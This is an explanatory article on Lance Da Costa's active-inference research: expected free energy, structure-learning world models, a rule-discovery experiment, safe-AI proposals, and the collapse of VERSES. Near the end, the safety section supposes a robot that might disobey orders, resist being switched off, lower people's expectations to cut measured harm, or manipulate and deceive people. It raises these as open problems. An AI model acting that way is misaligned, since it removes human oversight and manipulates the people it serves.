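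$$-\ln P(a\mid h) = \mathrm{KL}[P(s\mid a,h)\,\|\,P(s\mid h)] + \mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{H}[P(o\mid s,h)]\big].$$

The left side is low for actions the agent is likely to take. The right side is the expected free energy, which is risk plus ambiguity. An agent that meets the assumptions therefore acts as if it were minimising expected free energy.

The proof is correct, but it is easy to read too much into it. Suppose the wind makes a weathervane point left 80% of the time. The surprise of pointing left is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. Learning that it points left rules out every course of the wind that would have turned it right, and makes each of the others 1/0.8 times as probable, so the risk is ln(1/0.8), which is also 0.22. The equation therefore holds for the weathervane as well as for a person. "Preference" here means whatever the system tends to bring about, so by this definition the weathervane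 prefers to point left.

The second assumption also removes the ambiguity term, because H[P(o | s, h)] is zero if external events determine what the agent observes. Ambiguity returns when someone builds an agent with a coarser model of the world and specifies its preferences by hand. But the assumptions no longer hold for that agent, so the theorem does not imply that it should minimise expected free energy.

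Da Costa and his co-authors also argue that expected free energy makes an agent averse to losses, which would be useful in a surgical robot, for example. They illustrate this with a T-maze that has a gain of $1,000 in one upper arm and a loss of $1,000 in the other. In their account, an active inference agent checks the cue before choosing an arm, while an agent that maximises reward plus information gain is indifferent between checking the cue and gambling on an arm.

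Their formula doesn't give this result if log preferences equal the dollar amounts. The average of plus and minus 1,000 is zero, which is also the value of visiting the cue, so the two options have the same risk. Ambiguity is zero everywhere in this maze, and the recursive scheme also produces a tie. To prefer the cue, the agent would have to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Da Costa and colleagues point out that scoring the loss at −1,001 would make the reward maximiser cautious too.

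### Is the score chosen or derived?

Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley, three of the four critics in the dispute over Markov blankets, had already questioned where the score comes from in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020). Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, summarise their result as showing that simply extending variational free energy into the future does not produce exploration.

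The formula from the wet-pavement example shows this. Once the agent has seen an observation and updated its belief exactly, only the surprise, −ln p(o), remains. Its average over future observations is −E[ln p(o)], the log preference term alone. This average is the same for the cup and the wall. The 0.69 nats that favour the cup come from a term that expected free energy adds. The critics proposed an alternative score, the free energy of the expected future, which Cooper and Velasquez consider mathematically clearer.

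The agency paper is Da Costa's most direct answer, although it does not mention the critique. It connects the formula to physics, but the equation also holds for weathervanes, so it can't settle which score an agent should calculate. Elsewhere, the score is an assumption. *From pixels to planning* (2024), for instance, bases planning on a prior belief that the agent will follow paths with low expected free energy.

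Other researchers have tried to close the gap by starting from inference. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) starts from the view that choosing a policy should ideally be a matter of inference, and treats sophisticated inference as one of the specialised procedures that fall short of this. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) uses standard approximation methods instead of expected free energy.

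The free energy principle has therefore not been shown to require expected free energy. Expected free energy is still a reasonable choice, since it puts information and reward on one scale and includes older theories of experimental design and rational choice as special cases. Whether people decide this way is a separate question, which Da Costa and colleagues propose to answer by testing which model best fits people's choices. They note that people explore as well as pursue reward. This counts against pure reward maximisation, but several rival theories also predict it.

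## What did he do at VERSES and the ELLIS Institute, and where does he work now?

VERSES is a company listed on the Cboe Canada exchange that tried until June 2026 to turn active inference into commercial software. The company says it designed its main product, Genius, to make predictions and decisions under uncertainty for businesses. Its researchers included Friston, Da Costa and Conor Heins, as well as Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley, two of the critics in the dispute over Markov blankets.

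The date Da Costa joined VERSES is not established. VERSES Lab lists a paper he co-wrote in May 2022, but he was then a doctoral student at Imperial, and co-writing a paper with the lab's staff does not show that he worked there. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) lists VERSES as his only affiliation. The paper was first released in September 2024, and *Neural Computation* published it in 2025.

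In the same paper he thanks Yoshua Bengio and Bernhard Schölkopf for hosting research stays. Both study how machines can learn causes and effects from data. Schölkopf works at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, also in Tübingen. By November 2025 Da Costa was listing the ELLIS Institute as a second affiliation, so his time there overlapped with his work for VERSES.

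### World models from two building blocks

In most of the simulations described so far, a person wrote the generative model by hand. The rat, for example, did not have to learn that its maze had arms. An agent for unfamiliar places needs structure learning, which means working out which variables and connections its model should have, as well as their values. The number of possible structures grows very fast as variables are added. If one ignores the variables' names and rules out loops, there are 6 ways to connect three variables, 302 ways to connect five, and more than a trillion ways to connect ten.

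In the 2024 paper *Toward Universal and Interpretable World Models for Open-ended Learning Agents*, Da Costa and colleagues proposed searching a smaller family of models that meets four requirements. The family should be rich enough to describe any natural environment, yet small enough to search. People should be able to read each model, and an agent should be able to act, perceive and learn with it quickly. The first two requirements are hard to meet together. Computer programs, for instance, can describe almost anything, but there are far too many to search.

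In *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models*, Da Costa, Ansari and colleagues (2025) turn this into a design with two kinds of parts. For discrete processes they use hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state jumps between a finite number of values and the next value depends only on the present one. In the earlier example, the wet pavement left a belief of 0.82 that it had rained. If rain follows a rainy night with probability 0.7 and a dry night with probability 0.2, the belief in rain for the following night is 0.82 × 0.7 + 0.18 × 0.2, or about 0.61. Observing the pavement the next morning then updates that figure.

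For continuous processes they use switching linear dynamical systems:

$$x_{t+1} = A_{z_t}x_t + b_{z_t} + \text{noise}.$$

Here x is a continuous state, such as the position and velocity of a pool ball, and z is a discrete state that selects which simple rule applies. While the ball rolls freely, each step adds the velocity to the position. At a wall, the velocity changes sign. Each rule is linear, but together they produce a path with sharp corners. In the basic version, z switches with fixed probabilities, so the ball might bounce in the middle of the table. The "recurrent" version lets x influence z, so the ball bounces when it reaches the wall.

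An agent would choose how to stack these parts by setting four depths:

- **Temporal depth** is how many time steps the model covers.
- **Hierarchical depth** is how many levels it has. A state at one level sets the starting point for a trajectory at the level below, as a plan to pot the red ball sets the cue ball moving.
- **Factorial depth** is how many properties change independently. An object with 10 positions and 5 colours needs a transition table of 2,500 entries if the model treats each combination as a state, but only 100 + 25 if it keeps the two properties apart.
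- **Generalised depth** is how many orders of motion the model tracks, such as velocity and acceleration. This gives it memory. If the agent can control one of these orders, the hidden Markov model becomes the partially observable Markov decision process of the earlier simulations.

If each of the four depths could take five values, there would be only 625 designs to compare. This saving depends on the world having the structure the designs assume, and much remains to be learned once the depths are set, including how many states each factor has. The continuous part also still assumes white noise. Da Costa's generalised coordinates could in principle allow for noise that is correlated over time, but he and his co-authors leave that to future work.

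Their evidence is a review of earlier studies, mostly without performance figures. In *From pixels to planning*, which Da Costa co-wrote, stacked hidden Markov models generated short videos and jazz without neural networks. AXIOM, a VERSES system that Da Costa did not co-author, used switching linear systems to learn simple arcade games within 10,000 steps. Da Costa and his co-authors call it competitive with DreamerV3 and BBF, two leading neural systems, and say it needed significantly fewer parameters. A model of arm movement put two discrete layers on top of a continuous one, but the researchers had fixed its structure by hand. By Da Costa and his colleagues' account, none of these systems both stacks the two kinds of layer and learns its own structure. They call learning structure and parameters together at scale the core unsolved challenge. The videos and AXIOM relied on a method that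 adds parts to a model as data arrive, but it doesn't yet scale far enough.

Other groups now use language models to narrow the search. *CASSANDRA* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to suggest plausible causal connections from a description of the environment, then adjusts the graph to fit the data. The system in *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) fits and weighs several candidate models, picks an informative experiment, and uses the prediction errors to guide new proposals. The language models supply knowledge that Da Costa's design would have to learn or receive as a prior. The resulting models aren't always readable, though. CASSANDRA, for example, fills in the connections with neural networks.

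### Finding a rule by experiment

An agent that is unsure of its model's structure can also choose actions that would show it which structure is right. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Active inference and artificial reasoning* on a puzzle with three balls, each red, green or blue. The agent sees one ball at a time and has to name a colour. If the centre ball is green, the answer is green. If it is red, the answer is the colour of the left ball, and if it is blue, the colour of the right ball. The agent knows how looking and choosing work, but not this rule.

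The agent starts with 81 hypotheses, each stating that the colour of one particular ball determines which ball to copy. Any of three balls could be the one that matters, and there are 3³ = 27 ways to match its colours to positions. The agent keeps one table of counts for what it has seen and uses a formula called Bayesian model reduction to score every hypothesis against that table, without a separate learning run for each. It can also add an imagined outcome to the table and calculate how much its beliefs about the rules would change. This expected change becomes a new term in expected free energy, alongside what the agent would learn about the balls' colours (the states) and about how often each combination is correct (the parameters).

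At first the agent has no preference for correct answers, because wrong answers are informative too. Once the odds for one rule pass about nine million to one, it adopts that rule and starts to prefer correct answers. In the main example this happened on trial 18.

Friston and his co-authors then ran 64 games with and without the information terms, using the same sequences of balls. The score is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones.

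| What the agent sought to learn | Average trials to find the rule | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| States, parameters and rules | 19.4 | 150 |
| States only | 28.5 | 89.2 |
| Nothing (random choices) | Not found in about half the games | 51 |

Curiosity clearly helped, but these runs don't isolate the effect of the new term, because the second row drops parameters and rules together. Friston and colleagues removed the rules term by itself in only one game, where two hypotheses were still plausible after 32 trials. The results fit their suggestion that this term matters most near the end, when few hypotheses remain, but a single game is weak evidence for it.

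The agent was also overconfident. In one of the 64 games it adopted a wrong rule after six trials, which should almost never happen at odds of nine million to one. The list of hypotheses is also flawed. "Always copy the left ball" appears more than once because the instruction can come from any ball if its colour makes no difference. Identical hypotheses share their probability equally, so an agent facing that rule could never become confident enough to adopt it.

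Most of the reduction in difficulty came before the first trial. Without any assumption about what a rule looks like, there would be 2⁴³² ways to label the puzzle's combinations correct or incorrect. Assuming the right form for the rule left only 81. The paper was inspired by ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which an AI has to discover the rules without instructions, and acknowledges that it solves only a small part of that problem.

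### Learning what people want

In the MLST interview, Da Costa and the host, Tim Scarfe, compared AI that imitates human intelligence with AI that maximises capability. Da Costa's proposals for safe AI belong to the first approach. In active inference, an agent's generative model contains its preferences, so an agent that finds warmth probable moves towards the fire. Da Costa and colleagues therefore propose that an AI should learn the generative models of the people around it and act in ways that fit those models. They think this goes beyond safeguards on an AI's behaviour.

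They define a person's well-being as ln p(d), where d is what the person has experienced and p is the person's own model. Harm is −ln p(d), the surprise from the first pages. By this measure, the wet pavement did 0.60 nats of harm. The definition works only to the extent that people expect what they want. A commuter who sits in the same traffic jam every morning expects it and would still rather be elsewhere. They also point out that a rock at rest behaves exactly as one expects, but that this does not make it helpful.

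A modeller can represent expectations and preferences separately, but the AI then has to infer each from behaviour. Suppose someone picks tea over coffee 88% of the time. Under the softmax rule that active inference uses for choices, this percentage determines only the product of the preference's strength and the precision with which the person acts on it. A preference difference of 2 nats with precision 1 gives 88%, and so does a difference of 0.5 nats with precision 4. Observing more of the same choices will not separate strength from precision. Similarly, a person may take the left-hand path because they want what is there or because they are mistaken about what is there.

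Da Costa and his co-authors have a partial answer. An agent that minimises expected free energy acts to reduce its uncertainty about other people, so it would ask questions. They note that computational psychiatrists routinely find the model that best explains a patient's choices, but existing methods assume that the structure of the other person's model is known. They want an AI that can learn this structure too, and say that nobody has developed one yet. Understanding people would not make an AI kind, though. They warn that an adversarial agent could use the same knowledge to manipulate people, and that a benevolent one might deceive them for their own good.

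To show how one might write down an ethical rule, they sketch Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. In their version, the robot cares about only one variable, the person's harm h:

$$G = \mathrm{KL}[P(h\mid a,d)\,\|\,P(h\mid d)] + \mathrm{E}[-\ln P(o\mid h,d)].$$

Here a is the robot's course of action and d is its data so far. The two terms are again risk and ambiguity, and the preferred distribution, P(h | d), favours low harm.

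According to the paper, this should make the robot cautious, but that depends on which preferred distribution someone chooses. One suggested distribution has a probability that falls exponentially with harm. Suppose harm comes in whole nats, the robot can observe it directly, and one action causes exactly 1 nat while another has an equal chance of causing 0 or 2. The average harm is the same, but the divergence also rewards spread-out predictions, so the gamble scores 0.69 nats better and the robot takes it. If the preferred probability falls exponentially with the square of harm instead, the action that causes exactly 1 nat scores 0.31 nats better.

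For several people, the paper suggests giving each person the same preferred distribution and multiplying the distributions. With exponential distributions, this adds up everyone's harm, so 10 nats of harm to one person count as much as 1 nat to each of ten people. The paper treats this choice as an ethical and societal question outside its scope.

They expect the robot to learn the other two laws. Disobedience surprises people and so counts as harm, which gives the robot a reason to obey. It also has to exist to prevent harm, so it might learn to protect itself. But it would disobey an order if it judged that the person would be better off, and it might resist being switched off for the same reason. They recognize the problem of disobedience and suggest limiting the robot's powers until it understands people well enough. The definition of harm creates another problem, because the robot could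 reduce surprise by persuading people to expect less.

The case for inspectable models is simpler. If people can read an AI's model, they may be able to see what it believes and wants before it acts. The three-ball agent's feedback table has 1,296 entries and is readable only because the agent settles on one of 81 rules that its designers wrote out in words. A system that invents its own states will not label them, so somebody has to work out what each one stands for. A switching linear system may need thousands of simple pieces to follow a complicated motion closely. Da Costa and his co-authors also expect to use neural networks to speed up inference, which would add a part that is hard to read. Whether the models stay readable at scale is untested, and Da Costa and colleagues list safety demonstrations as future work.

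### The end of AI research at VERSES

VERSES ran out of money before anyone there could do that work. BriefGlance's company profile, *verses ai inc*, reports that VERSES cut about half its workforce in January 2026. The founders, Gabriel René and Dan Mapes, resigned on 10 February for personal reasons, according to VERSES AI's *David T. Scott Appointed Interim CEO, Succeeding Gabriel René* (2026). Scott, the interim CEO, planned to turn the research into products and earn revenue soon, starting with financial services.

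On 18 June Scott announced that four months of attempts to raise money, merge or sell assets had failed, and that VERSES AI would stop its AI research and development. The president and the chief technology officer resigned after disagreements with the board, partly over unpaid wages. Cboe Canada suspended trading in the shares the next day. The company was then worth about C$3.7 million, according to Stockwatch's *Verses AI suspended by Cboe* (2026).

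The announcement does not mention Da Costa. His last documented affiliations are VERSES and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, which are listed on his December 2025 paper with Friston and colleagues, along with a VERSES email address. He is unlikely to still have a research job at VERSES and may have kept his place in Tübingen, but where he works now is not established.
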